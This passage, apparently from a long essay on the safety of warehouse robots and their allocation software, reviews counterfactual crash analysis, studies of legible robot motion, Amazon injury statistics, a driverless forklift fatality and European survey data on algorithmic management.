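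In the paper's main example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing 1 and 3 together prevents the crash, although those two could not cause it by themselves. Similarly, a warehouse manager who clears away one badly placed pallet after an accident could wrongly expect this to prevent another.

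The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of obstacles. If the track has 19 obstacles and the one the car hits must stay, there are more than 260,000 combinations of the others to remove. Yaacov and colleagues first try 50 random removals. They give an obstacle a higher score if it belongs to a small set whose removal changed the outcome, then remove the highest-scoring obstacles first. They tested this method on 1,500 crashes, using 15 track settings in two driving simulators. The method always took fewer simulation runs than trying the combinations in order of size, but the reduction varied widely. In the quickest case it took 52 runs instead of 161, and in the slowest 2,305 instead of 3,169.

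Because the experiment runs the actual controller, it avoids the main weakness of surrogates. It is a test that produces an explanation, so testing and explanation are less distinct than the substitution thesis suggests. However, the quality of the result depends on how accurate the simulator is, and the experiment identifies causes in the scene, not in the network. The investigator might learn that the robot would have stopped if a trolley and a pallet had been elsewhere. This would justify keeping that corner clear, but engineers would still have to work out how to improve the detector.

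The method also assumes that removing one obstacle leaves the others where they were. This is reasonable for pallets but not for the allocation policy, because removing one robot would change the jobs of many others, and a few minutes later the whole floor would look different. An investigator could still replay the shift with one assignment changed, but the result would depend on how well the simulator predicted everybody's movements from then on.

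Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss the "Molly problem", which shows the need for records most clearly. An unoccupied driverless car hits a girl named Molly, and nobody sees it happen. In a survey of 296 people, 97% expected the car's software to detect that it had hit someone, and 94% thought the car should have stopped. Atakishiyev and colleagues propose logging each of the car's actions with an explanation. The sensor recording and software version are more important than the explanations, because investigators can use them to create and test an explanation later. If the log contained only explanations, nobody could check whether they were true.

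### Intervening in time and giving workers reasons

An explanation can help someone intervene if it reveals a mistake they can recognise. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers put a small sticker on a 35-mile-an-hour speed sign. A Tesla read the sign as 85 and accelerated. If the dashboard had announced that the limit was 85, a passenger could have noticed the error and stopped the car.

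Warehouse robots have no one on board, and a supervisor cannot follow explanations from 40 robots at once. For urgent hazards, a speed cap or a scanner is much more reliable than a message that someone has to read. Explanations are more useful once a robot has stopped and needs permission to continue. If it reports that an empty pallet is blocking the way, the supervisor has time to check the camera.

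Such messages may also affect who is to blame. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) compares a medical "Oracle" that gives no explanations with an "AI Colleague" that does, and argues that explainability is crucial to how the law divides responsibility between doctors, hospitals and manufacturers. In a warehouse, a supervisor who had seen a reason and approved it might be harder to excuse than one who had only received an instruction. A manufacturer could therefore have a motive to add explanations that do little for safety.

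Workers have a different reason for wanting an explanation. A picker who gets heavy jobs every afternoon may want to know why, and she can't learn that from a low injury rate across the warehouse. The policy could reduce total injuries while giving most of the remaining strain to the same few people. Records can show that the work is unevenly divided, but not whether the employer has a good reason for it. *“Just” Accuracy?* argues similarly, against London, that fairness in allocating medical resources demands explainability.

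Post-hoc methods do not supply such a reason either. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, distinguish between describing how a model reached a result and giving good reasons for it. A feature-importance score could show the picker that distance counted for more than her lifting total, but not that it ought to. McDermid and colleagues trace that kind of justification to the people who chose the data and the goals during development.

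The employer can give a picker a true reason for her share of the work without explaining the neural network, by deciding how to divide the work and enforcing that decision in conventional code. For example, the code could divide lifts over 15 kilograms among pickers in proportion to hours worked. The picker could then check her total against the rule and argue against the rule if she thought it was unfair.

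### When a record is enough

A good record from testing and monitoring can replace an understanding of the policy only if a dangerous policy would have produced a noticeably worse record. The difference must also show before too many people are hurt, and the record must still apply to what the policy will do next. These requirements give five conditions.

1. Harm is observable. People must be able to detect the harm soon after it happens and connect it to the policy.
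2. Exposure is large. There must be enough occasions for harm to separate an acceptable rate from an unacceptable one.
3. Conditions are stable. The software, the site and people's behaviour must stay close to those in the record.
4. Early failures are tolerable or bounded. The record takes time to build, and something else has to limit the harm until then.
5. The system can be withdrawn. A bad record protects people only if the operator can act on it.

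Drug trials are designed to meet these conditions. One trial tested whether beta-carotene and retinol could prevent lung cancer in people at high risk of it. The researchers stopped the trial early because more people developed cancer in the treated group than in the comparison group. They did not need to know how the supplements caused harm, because they had counted the cancers, compared large groups, and could stop handing out the pills.

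The two policies in the example warehouse do not meet the conditions equally well.

| Condition | Steering policy | Allocation policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is observable | Mostly: collisions are obvious, and radio tags reveal missed pickers | Partly: crowding is easy to count, but strain appears late and has other causes |
| Exposure is large | Yes for missed detections, no for serious injuries | No for strain: there are only 25 pickers |
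| Conditions are stable | Yes, if the software and layout stay fixed | Rarely: orders, staff and working habits keep changing |
| Early failures are bounded | Mostly, by the scanner, brake and speed caps | Only if somebody knows what limits are safe |
| The system can be withdrawn | Yes, within minutes | The software can, but the strain remains |

For collisions, the operator can reasonably rely on testing and monitoring the steering policy, provided it keeps the software fixed and the scanner and brake working. The fleet makes 300,000 close passes a year, enough to test a claimed miss rate of one in 100,000. Because no record exists on the first day, the operator would still have to start with a few slow robots and raise the speed in steps. It would need new evidence at each speed, since results at half speed do not show how the robots behave at full speed.

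This conclusion does not cover every injury the steering policy can cause. A picker who stumbles when a robot turns round may never report it, so the operator still needs the rule against sudden turns near people.

The warehouse has only 25 pickers, so evidence about strain injuries builds up slowly even though the allocation policy makes 2.16 million rounds of decisions a year. Suppose two pickers injure their backs in a normal year, and a new policy raises this to three. Even if the old rate were known exactly, the warehouse would need about 15 years of records for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. By then the policy would have caused about 15 extra back injuries. Pooling records from 15 similar warehouses could reduce the wait to a year, but there would still be about 15 extra injuries across them.

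Withdrawing the allocation policy is also less effective than withdrawing the steering policy. The steering policy's misses stop as soon as the operator stops the robots. By the time the first pickers develop back injuries under a bad allocation policy, the others have already done the same work for months. The warehouse may also have cut staff because the new policy filled orders faster, which would make it difficult to return to the old one.

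Explaining individual assignments would not solve this. Even a fully accurate account of why the policy sent a picker to a bottom shelf would not show how many such lifts her back can take. To estimate that and set limits before anyone is injured, the employer needs evidence about how lifting, pace and rest affect people. A readable allocation policy would also help, because safety staff could check before the first shift whether its rules took those limits into account.

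## Experiments on people working near unpredictable robots

Laboratory experiments give employers some evidence about how robots affect people. Researchers change how a robot moves and measure the speed, mistakes or stress of a person working beside it. The experiments below are mostly about motion, so they are more relevant to the steering policy than to the allocation policy.

### Predictable and legible motion

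Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, call a robot's motion *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who does not know the goal can quickly and confidently work it out.

These two properties can conflict. Suppose a warehouse robot is driving to the right-hand one of two charging bays, which are 10 metres ahead and 2 metres apart. Most people would expect it to drive in a straight line, but halfway there a picker could still easily think it was going to the left-hand bay. If it swung further to the right at first, the picker could tell sooner where it was going, although the route would look odd to someone who already knew its destination.

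Dragan and Srinivasa model this by assuming that observers expect efficient movement. If efficiency means a short path and both goals seem equally likely at the start, then

probability of a goal ∝ e^(−k × detour)

The detour for a goal is the distance travelled so far, plus the shortest remaining distance to that goal, minus the shortest distance from the start to the goal. Suppose k is 5 per metre, and the robot starts midway between the lines of the two bays. Halfway along the straight route to the right-hand bay, it has made no detour for that bay and a 20-centimetre detour for the left-hand one, so the observer gives the right-hand bay a probability of 73%. If the robot is a metre further to the right at that point, the detours are 20 and 76 centimetres, and the probability rises to 94%, although the route is only 20 centimetres longer.

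Pickers usually need legible motion, which lets them infer a robot's goal from how it moves, because nobody tells them which job each robot has. But motion can reveal only the robot's current goal. If a robot swings to the right to show its goal and the allocation policy reassigns it halfway, the swing will have misled anyone who acted on it.

Engineers may also be wrong about what people expect. Dragan and Srinivasa tested their model online with 432 people, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot and a human arm. Overall, the predictable path matched people's expectations better and the legible path revealed the goal better, but both effects were small. For the robot, the supposedly predictable path matched expectations no better than the legible one. When the researchers asked five more people how the robot would reach for the object, each gave a different answer. One expected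 the robot to push against a second object for support.

Legible motion helped more when people worked with a real robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people prepared tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people needed 33% less time to identify the cup with legible motion than with predictable motion. They did not finish significantly sooner, though, partly because some looked back at the robot to check.

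Keenan and Dessing (2025) similarly found that people in virtual reality were better at taking a peg from a robot arm when they could see earlier what they would have to do (*Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*).

### Unpredictable paths, speed and control

*Auswirkung von Autonomie und Geschwindigkeit in der virtuellen Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration* (Koppenborg, Lungfiel and colleagues, 2013) tested unpredictable robot paths in virtual reality. In the experiment, 28 people inspected workpieces that an industrial robot held up for them, while also doing a separate production task. The robot repeated the same pattern of movements for one group, but often changed direction and left its usual path for the other. Both groups worked with the robot at speeds of 0.75 and 1.4 metres a second.

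People took an average of 4.9 seconds to inspect a workpiece correctly with the unpredictable robot and 4.3 seconds with the predictable one. This 14% difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), and predictability had no significant effect on the production task. The faster speed raised workload scores on a standard questionnaire from 40.7 to 44.7, a statistically significant increase (η² = 0.2, meaning speed explained about a fifth of the relevant variation). Speed had smaller effects on anxiety and perceived danger. A later journal article, *Effects of movement speed and predictability in human–robot collaboration* (2017), apparently covers the same experiment. It also links unpredictable paths to worse performance, and speed to higher workload and anxiety.

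If this pattern is general, asking pickers whether they feel anxious could miss some of the effect of unpredictable robots, because that part would show up as slower work. The evidence for the pattern is weak, though. The unpredictable robot changed direction more often, which may have delayed people even if it did not surprise them. The groups were also small. An experiment with 14 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, and the difference in inspection times was about 0.8.

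Three other experiments varied a robot arm's speed, but not how predictable its path was. *User Experience and Physiological Response in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gervasi, Aliev and colleagues, 2022) and *Do Speed and Proximity Affect Human-Robot Collaboration with an Industrial Robot Arm?* (Story, Webb and colleagues, 2022) used real robots. *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction* (Haney, Ammons and Choi, 2025), from America's occupational safety research institute and Texas Tech University, used virtual reality.

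| Study | People and task | What varied | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervasi and colleagues | 42 people bolted parts together | Speed (30, 90 or 270 degrees a second at the joints), distance (30 or 40 cm), control of timing | Felt safety, comfort, trust, emotions, skin conductance, heart rate |
| Story and colleagues | 83 people fitted pipes into blocks | Speed (0.15, 0.20 or 0.25 metres a second), distance (20 or 30 cm) | Workload, trust, positions of person and robot |
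| Haney and colleagues | 56 people picked objects from a table shared with the robot | Speed (60, 120 or 180 degrees a second at the joints), arm size, number of joints | Fear, surprise, workload, trust, task time, hand speed |

Faster robots raised workload in the two studies that measured it, largely because people felt rushed. Story and colleagues found that ratings of time pressure rose by 11 points between the slowest and fastest speeds, while the overall workload score, an average of six ratings, rose by only 2.5. Frustration was highest at the slowest speed, when some people began reading posters on the laboratory wall. Haney and colleagues also found that, as speed increased, time pressure rose most and frustration fell. People therefore seem to experience a robot's speed partly as the pace of their own work. In the example warehouse, the allocation policy also controls that pace.

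In the study by Gervasi and colleagues, the robot either waited for the person to press a button or continued automatically after 25 seconds. With the automatic timer, people felt less safe and less comfortable, and they trusted the robot less. A fixed 25-second wait is easy to predict, so predictability did not make up for the loss of control. Warehouse pickers might also dislike a regular stream of jobs that they cannot pause.

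Distance had little effect in either study that varied it, but the settings differed by only 10 centimetres.

### Feeling safe and being safe

Most of these studies cannot show whether people's sense of safety matched their actual safety. Gervasi and colleagues recorded signs of stress but did not measure how close anyone came to a collision. In the two virtual-reality studies of speed, the robot could not injure anybody. Haney and colleagues found that average fear rose from 1.18 to 1.67 on a six-point scale as the robot sped up, but people worked just as fast and moved their hands at the same speed.

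Story and colleagues found that their robot kept at least the set distance from people's heads and hands in 99.8% of measurements, and no collisions occurred. People's trust was high at every speed, which in this case matched the robot's record. But when the robot was set to stay 30 centimetres away instead of 20, people's heads were on average 10 centimetres closer to its base while it was avoiding them. People may have offset the extra margin by moving closer. A manufacturer that widens a robot's safety margin should therefore check the resulting distances as well as the robot's settings.

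How safe people felt did not match their measured safety in a trial with a mobile robot. Jafari, Tsai and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot*, had ten young men each walk towards the robot 20 times in a corridor 3.2 metres wide. Two of the robot's four navigation methods reacted to its distance from the person. The other two reacted to the time to collision, which is that distance divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. For example, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second and a picker walking towards it at 1.6 would collide in two seconds if they were 6.2 metres apart. One method of each type also predicted positions up to two seconds ahead.

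The methods based on time to collision slowed the robot earlier and kept it further from a potential collision, but they also made it nearly stop just before it reached the pedestrian. Some participants thought the robot was hesitating and reported more discomfort. Comfort ratings were broadly similar for all four methods, so the gain in measured safety did not clearly make people feel safer. Adding predictions made no significant difference to any rating.

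Slowing robots more gently might help. In *Collaborative Meat Processing in Virtual Reality* (2018), people preferred a large industrial robot to slow gradually as it approached rather than come in faster and slow abruptly. The Machinery Regulation covers stress as well as contact, so manufacturers need to both measure distances and ask people how they feel.

### Signals of intent

A robot can also signal its movements in advance. Koppenborg and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which people reacted more positively to a robot's movements when it did this. Other researchers have tried projected images, sounds and LEDs as signals. Reinhardt, Pereira and colleagues, in *Dominance and Movement Cues of Robot Motion*, thought these would be less suitable for close cooperation because people working closely with a robot are more likely to watch its body, so they tested a movement signal instead.

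In one experiment, 25 people assembled cardboard sandwiches while a robot arm simulated seasoning them with empty bottles. When a collision was possible, the arm either stopped or carried on. In half of the versions, it first backed off for a second to signal that it had detected the person. Trust, rated on a five-point scale, averaged 3.31 when the arm stopped, whether or not it backed off first, and 2.63 when it carried on without a signal. The stopping therefore probably mattered more than the signal. Backing off and stopping also lengthened the robot's task from 80 to 125 seconds.

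None of the four versions seemed significantly more predictable than the others. One participant preferred the robot to ignore people completely, because that made it easier to estimate what would happen next. Another was annoyed when the robot kept going, because this could have led to a collision.

Lamps might work better for warehouse pickers, who are often several metres from a robot and looking at a shelf. But the allocation policy must not be able to cancel a turn once a lamp has signalled it, or pickers will learn to ignore the lamp.

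A robot can vary its movements and still be good to work with. Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, concluded that people respond well to a robot that adapts its motion to them, reporting smoother teamwork and more satisfied workers. Pickers may find it easier to accept a robot that changes its path to make room for them than one that changes its path because of an order they cannot see.

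### Getting used to robots

Early reactions to a robot may not last. Haney and colleagues found that people's fear and surprise fell over 27 short trials, while their trust rose and they moved their hands faster. Lower stress is good, but pickers who expect robots to stop may also watch them less. In the sandwich experiment, 22 of the 25 participants kept working when the robot stopped for them.

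Experience also does not make every robot movement predictable. *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes an online test in which 50 people tried to predict a robot's motion before and after watching example videos. Dragan and Srinivasa report from preliminary work that watching such examples helped with more natural motion but had severe limitations, especially when the motion was less natural. Employers therefore cannot assume that training will make up for a robot's unnatural motion.

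### What the laboratory leaves out

Laboratory robots are often much slower than warehouse robots. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a 15-person study with a real robot arm limited to 5 centimetres a second, one-thirtieth of the top speed in the example warehouse. Virtual reality allows higher speeds, but participants know they cannot get hurt.

The sessions were also short. The sandwich experiment lasted about 20 minutes and the one by Gervasi and colleagues about 90. Each pedestrian in the corridor trial met the robot 20 times, as many close passes as a picker in the example warehouse has in ten hours. Even if none of the trial's 200 encounters ended in a collision, the failure-free rule would exclude only collision rates above 1.5% per encounter. The participants were often students or other volunteers, although Haney and colleagues recruited only people who had worked in manufacturing,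 warehousing or stockrooms. In all of these studies, people worked with one robot at a time, so the results cannot show what it is like to keep track of several in a crowded aisle.

None of these experiments varied how predictably jobs were allocated. The study by Gervasi and colleagues came closest, with a button that changed who decided when the next step began but left the order of the steps the same.

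A warehouse could test the effect of unpredictable job assignments separately from that of unpredictable robot movement. On some shifts, each picker would see a fixed list of the next ten jobs. On others, the software could change the next job until the moment it started. The mix of jobs, the average pace and the robots' driving rules would be the same on both. If 25 pickers each worked both kinds of shift, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an average change in workload of about 0.6 standard deviations (of the differences between each picker's two scores). The trial could show within weeks whether unpredictable assignments make the work feel harder or cause more mistakes. The employer would need injury records to find out whether they injure people over several years.

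## Injury records, accident investigations and worker surveys

Employers' injury records cover the years of ordinary work that laboratory experiments leave out. Amazon's are especially useful because the company has run warehouses with and without robots at the same time.

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that Amazon's robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than its traditional ones, but 77% more non-severe injuries. The data came from more than 140 American warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Greenwood's university, George Mason, explains in *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* that severe injuries, including broken bones and bad falls, made people miss work. Non-severe injuries were mostly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion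 problems, which often put people on light duty.

Robots take over much of the heavy lifting and long-distance walking, which probably explains the fall in severe injuries. The work left to people is faster and less varied. These percentages imply that total injuries were higher with robots unless at least two-thirds of injuries at traditional warehouses were severe.

### How the comparison works and what could distort it

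Comparing average injury rates would be misleading if Amazon had put its robots in buildings that were already unusually safe or dangerous. Burtch and colleagues list their design as difference-in-differences-in-differences, which compares changes in injury rates instead of their levels.

As an invented example, suppose that in peak weeks the strain rate rises by three injuries per 100 workers at robotic warehouses and by one at traditional warehouses. Permanent differences between the buildings cannot explain the extra two injuries per 100 workers, and neither can anything that affects all warehouses equally in peak weeks. A third comparison could use staff whose jobs the robots did not change. If the same calculation gave 0.5 for them, the estimated effect would fall from two to 1.5.

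Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at robotic warehouses at least partly to the pace of work. These injuries rose especially sharply around Prime Day and the winter holidays, when orders peak. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some had to pick two to three times as many items an hour as people at traditional sites.

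Warehouses may also bring in inexperienced staff in peak weeks, which could be easier where pickers work with robots. In *Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025), an employee who developed training materials at an American retailer said that pickers could start working with robots after an hour of instruction, while the older methods took several weeks. If Amazon's robotic sites took on more beginners at peak times, inexperience could explain some of the injuries that seem to come from the pace of work.

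Differences in how often managers give injured workers light work could also distort the result. Suppose a traditional warehouse has 100 severe injuries and 52 non-severe ones. Managers at a robotic warehouse with the same injuries might find light work for 40 of the people who would otherwise have stayed at home. The robotic warehouse would then record 60 severe injuries (40% fewer) and 92 non-severe ones (77% more). The peak-season pattern is some evidence against this explanation, because light work is unlikely to be easier to find in the busiest weeks.

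### Why earlier reports found more serious injuries

Earlier reports seemed to find the opposite. The news organisation Reveal analysed internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses and found injury rates 50% higher at those with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American trade unions, calculated 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019. Anway reports on the labour site OnLabor that this was more than 54% above the rate at other Amazon sites, which implies about 5.1 serious injuries per 100 workers at those sites.

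Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "serious". Reveal's investigation, as copied in the AI Incident Database, defines serious injuries as those requiring days off or job restrictions. Its total therefore includes light-duty cases, many of which Burtch and colleagues would count as non-severe. The table applies their percentages to an invented traditional warehouse where half of the injuries Reveal would call serious lead to time off.

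| Type of injury | Traditional warehouse | Robotic warehouse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time off work | 50 | 30 | 40% lower |
| Light duty | 50 | 88.5 | 77% higher |
| Both | 100 | 118.5 | 18.5% higher |

The different definitions can therefore reverse the result, but they may not explain the full gap. They would produce a 54% increase only if time-off injuries made up just a fifth of serious injuries at traditional sites. The earlier figures are also simple comparisons between groups of warehouses, so other differences between the sites may explain some of the gap.

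The earlier reports also blamed the pace of work. Reveal found that Amazon expected workers to handle about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones, according to Carrier Management (2020). Anway describes Candace Dixon, a worker who had to shelve an item every 11 seconds, or about 330 an hour. After shelving nearly 100,000 items in two months, she had bulging discs and chronic back pain, which her doctor attributed entirely to the job.

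Amazon chose those quotas, so the comparison shows the combined effect of the robots and how the company uses them. The same robots might do less harm with lower quotas. *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths* (De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic, 2025) similarly found that in Europe, robots made work safer only in high-tech sectors and in countries with strong protection for workers.

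### Amazon's reply and its latest figures

Amazon disputed Reveal's definition of a serious injury and said that the recuperation time it grants had inflated the numbers. It later reported that its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable injuries (those needing more than basic first aid) and lost-time injuries (those requiring time away from work) than its other sites in 2022. It presented this as evidence that robotics improves safety. The lower lost-time rate fits the findings of Burtch and colleagues. The lower recordable rate is harder to reconcile with the 77% increase they found, but Amazon's figure covers a later year and does not adjust for differences between the sites.

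In its latest figures, from March 2026, Amazon reports that its worldwide recordable injury rate has fallen by 43% in six years and its lost-time injury rate by 70%. It earlier reported that these rates had fallen by 28% and 75% since 2019 at its American sites. If half of the recordable injuries at those sites in 2019 had led to lost time, the American figures would mean that the rate of recordable injuries without lost time had risen by 19%.

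*Failure to Deliver* (Strategic Organizing Center, 2025) reports a similar change in the mix of injuries. Between 2021 and 2024, lost-time injuries at Amazon's American facilities fell from 2.4 to 1.2 per 100 full-time workers, while light-duty injuries were at 4.5 in both years. The counts alone don't show whether Amazon prevented the worst injuries or found light work for more of the people who got hurt. Strains and sprains still made up about 57% of recordable injuries in Amazon's safety report for 2024.

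Amazon's apparent progress also depends on the starting year. The Strategic Organizing Center sees no meaningful improvement since 2020, when the total injury rate was 6.6 per 100 workers, compared with 6.0 in 2024. But the rate has fallen by about a quarter since 2021, when it was 7.9. These company-wide trends don't isolate the effect of robots, because Amazon also changed its training, equipment and inspections.

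Some injuries never reach the records. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026) cites an estimate that official data may miss up to 70% of occupational injuries. The US Senate's HELP Committee, which oversees health and labour, accused Amazon of manipulating its injury data to make its warehouses look safer.

*Pain Points* (Gutelius and Pinto, 2023) surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers. Of these, 41% said they had been injured on the job (Retail Brew, *Amazon says new robots will improve safety*, 2023), as did 51% of those with more than three years at the company (Fortune, 2023). At seven recorded injuries per 100 workers a year, only about 30% of workers would have a recorded injury within five years. Part of the gap may be due to minor injuries that never needed treatment, and injured workers may also have been more willing to respond.

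Unrecorded injuries would not distort the comparison by Burtch and colleagues if robotic and traditional sites left the same share of injuries out of their records. But if workers with higher quotas are more reluctant to stop and report a sore back, the true rise in strains at robotic sites is larger than 77%.

### The driverless forklift

On 9 December 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling plant in Washington State. He had worked there for about a year. The plant's forklifts navigated by lasers and reflectors, and had safety sensors to detect objects or people in their path. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) gives the following likely sequence of events, based on preliminary data.

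1. A strip of plastic wrap from a pallet caught on the forklift's raised forks and hung into the area the sensors covered. The forklift stopped and sounded an alarm.
2. The coordinator bent or knelt under the forks to remove the plastic, without first pressing the emergency stop. The sensors did not cover the place where he was.
3. When he pulled the plastic away, the forklift automatically resumed its task. The forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover.
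4. A colleague heard noises over the radio and saw him slumped over the forklift. It started moving again before the colleague could reach the emergency stop.

The sensors stopped the forklift for a piece of plastic but could not detect the man beneath its forks. The mistake was to treat an empty sensor field as proof that nobody was in danger. Every component may have worked as designed, and a performance level, which measures dangerous failures of the safety circuit, would not have revealed this mistake.

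The manufacturer's manual instructed workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle. Someone would then have to reset the forklift by hand. A sticker on the forklift also warned people not to work under raised forks. But loose plastic often set off the alarms, so clearing it may have become routine.

The investigators recommended training workers in the specific hazards of these vehicles, with refresher courses and spot checks. A slideshow version of the report from the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries adds that employers should include the manufacturer's safety requirements in their written procedures. After the accident, the company trained staff to use the emergency stop and told them to cut the plastic away with a long-handled tool.

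The tool is a good measure because it keeps people out from under the forks. The training works only if people follow the procedure every time. Requiring a manual reset after every obstacle would also have protected someone who forgot to use the emergency stop, but frequent alarms would have meant frequent resets.

An injury rate could not have shown any of this. Reveal counted 14,000 serious injuries at Amazon's warehouses in 2019, and one more death would have changed that total by less than 0.01%. Yet after a single investigation, every owner of a similar forklift knows to check whether it can restart while someone is under the forks, although one investigation cannot show how often such accidents happen.

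Investigators have trouble finding enough cases to answer that. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues explain in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* that robot injuries have no standard classification codes, so Washington's investigators search injury records for keywords and rely on reports from inspectors. They found another case in which a man moved a cable beside a demolition robot without using the emergency stop. His remote control bumped the machine, which moved and pinned him to a wall. Both accidents happened while someone was fixing a small problem next to a machine that could still move. Two cases are enough to justify looking for this hazard elsewhere.

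The forklift's restart rule was also in its manual, so investigators could work out why it moved. If a learned policy had controlled the forklift, they might have needed the sensor recording and the exact software version to do the same.

### Health under algorithmic management

Surveys can reach workers whose complaints never become injury records or investigations. *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026) analyses telephone interviews from April and May 2022 with a random sample of 27,242 workers across all sectors in the European Union, Norway and Iceland.

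The interviewers asked workers whether their organisation used digital devices to monitor their work, to allocate tasks, working time or shifts automatically, or to have third parties rate their performance. About 30% of workers reported each of these practices. The interviewers also asked about health problems in the past year that work had caused or made worse.

The table shows how much higher the odds of each problem were among workers who reported each practice. The researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, type of employment, country, sector, the other two practices, and five sources of stress at work, such as time pressure and lack of autonomy.

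| Health problem | Monitoring | Allocating tasks, hours or shifts | Rating performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall fatigue | 12% | No clear link | No clear link |
| Stress, depression or anxiety | 11% | No clear link | No clear link |
| Bone, joint or muscle problems | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Headaches or eyestrain | 9% | 8% | 17% |
| Accidents or injuries | 14% | No clear link | No clear link |

These differences are small. If 30% of workers without automatic allocation had bone, joint or muscle problems, 7% higher odds would mean that about 31.4% of workers with it had them. By comparison, each additional source of stress raised the odds of such problems by 44%. When the researchers let the effect of the three practices on accidents vary by country, it was statistically significant only in Greece and Sweden.

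Adjusting for stress may hide part of the harm. If an allocation policy hurts people by putting them under time pressure, comparing only workers with equal time pressure removes that harm from the estimate. Müller and colleagues found that workers who reported more of the three practices also reported more sources of stress, although the correlation was weak (0.19).

Other factors could make the link look stronger than it is. The survey divided the economy into ten sectors, one of which combined commerce, transport, logistics, hotels and restaurants, so a warehouse picker and a hotel receptionist were in the same group. The picker is probably more likely to receive tasks from a device, and also more likely to have a sore back from lifting. Because the analysis did not adjust for lifting, it could link the device to back pain even if the device does no harm.

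The survey also took place only once, so it cannot show whether people's health changed after their employer introduced the software. Müller and colleagues think poor health is unlikely to have affected how people answered questions about the software, but they cannot rule it out. Workers may not know that an algorithm assigns their jobs. University graduates were overrepresented, and the researchers think this probably led them to underestimate how common these practices are and how strongly they relate to health.

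*Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues, 2026), an editorial in the *Scandinavian Journal of Work, Environment & Health*, summarises a review of 39 studies from 2022 to 2024. The editorial concludes that algorithmic management often increases demands on workers while reducing their autonomy and support from colleagues. Evidence of benefits is limited and mostly theoretical. Involving workers in decisions about the software seems to reduce the harm more than transparency does.

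Bowdler and colleagues cite a larger estimate from the same European survey, a 16.5% increase in health issues for each one-unit increase in the intensity of algorithmic management. Müller and colleagues found that the odds of each health problem rose 6% to 11% with each additional practice. The two analyses measured health differently, and Müller and colleagues' adjustment for stress probably also lowered their estimate. Such different figures from the same interviews are a good reason not to use either to predict injuries at a particular warehouse.

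The editorial calls for studies that follow workers over time and for standard ways to measure algorithmic management. Without them, researchers can say that workers managed by these systems tend to report worse health, but not how much of the difference the systems cause.

### Comparing the evidence

The Amazon injury records and the European survey both link automated work with strain. Pace is a plausible reason, and laboratory participants also felt more rushed when robots moved faster. The two sources are less consistent about sudden injuries. Burtch and colleagues found fewer severe injuries with robots, while the survey found no clear link between automatic allocation and accidents. Both results can be right, because a robot can take over dangerous lifting whether or not software also assigns people's jobs. The forklift death is also compatible with fewer severe injuries overall, because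 a machine can prevent many injuries and still introduce a new fatal hazard.

Kowalski surveyed 1,506 hourly workers at 16 warehouses belonging to one retailer, where people did the same jobs with robots, conveyor belts or hand-pulled carts. Workers in robotic warehouses reported less control over their work, less support and lower job satisfaction than those using carts, but their answers were similar to those of workers in warehouses with conveyors. A conveyor's movements are easy to understand, so opacity is probably not the main cause of these complaints. The survey measured how people felt about their jobs and did not count injuries.

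None of this evidence identifies the software in use. The Amazon study compares warehouses with and without robots over five years, during which the company may have changed its software many times. The European survey would count a simple shift-scheduling app and a learned policy that reassigns jobs every ten seconds as the same practice. Accident records can be just as vague. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) includes a 2018 accident in which an Amazon warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 workers in hospital, but even the robot's maker is unknown.

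If injury records don't include the software version, an average can hide a dangerous policy. Suppose all of a company's robotic warehouses started with the same rate of strain injuries. Half then used an allocation policy that left the rate unchanged, and the other half used one that raised it by 154%. The average increase would be 77%. The company could prevent all the extra injuries by changing the software at half its sites, but its records would show only that robotic warehouses had more strains.

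## How an allocation system is assessed for worker safety

An assessor can examine an allocation policy's assignments from the first day, even if nobody knows why the policy produced them. The assessor can measure how often each picker meets a robot, how fast jobs arrive and how often they change. Injury records may take years to reveal a bad policy, and people keep doing the harmful work in the meantime.

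### From orders to assignments

An allocation policy starts with a list of waiting jobs and the positions of the robots and workers. Conventional software scores each possible pairing, usually by the estimated time it will take, and looks for the set of pairings with the lowest total score. It sends out the assignments and repeats the calculation as orders arrive and jobs finish. A learned policy may produce assignments without calculating these scores, but the reward used in its training serves the same purpose.

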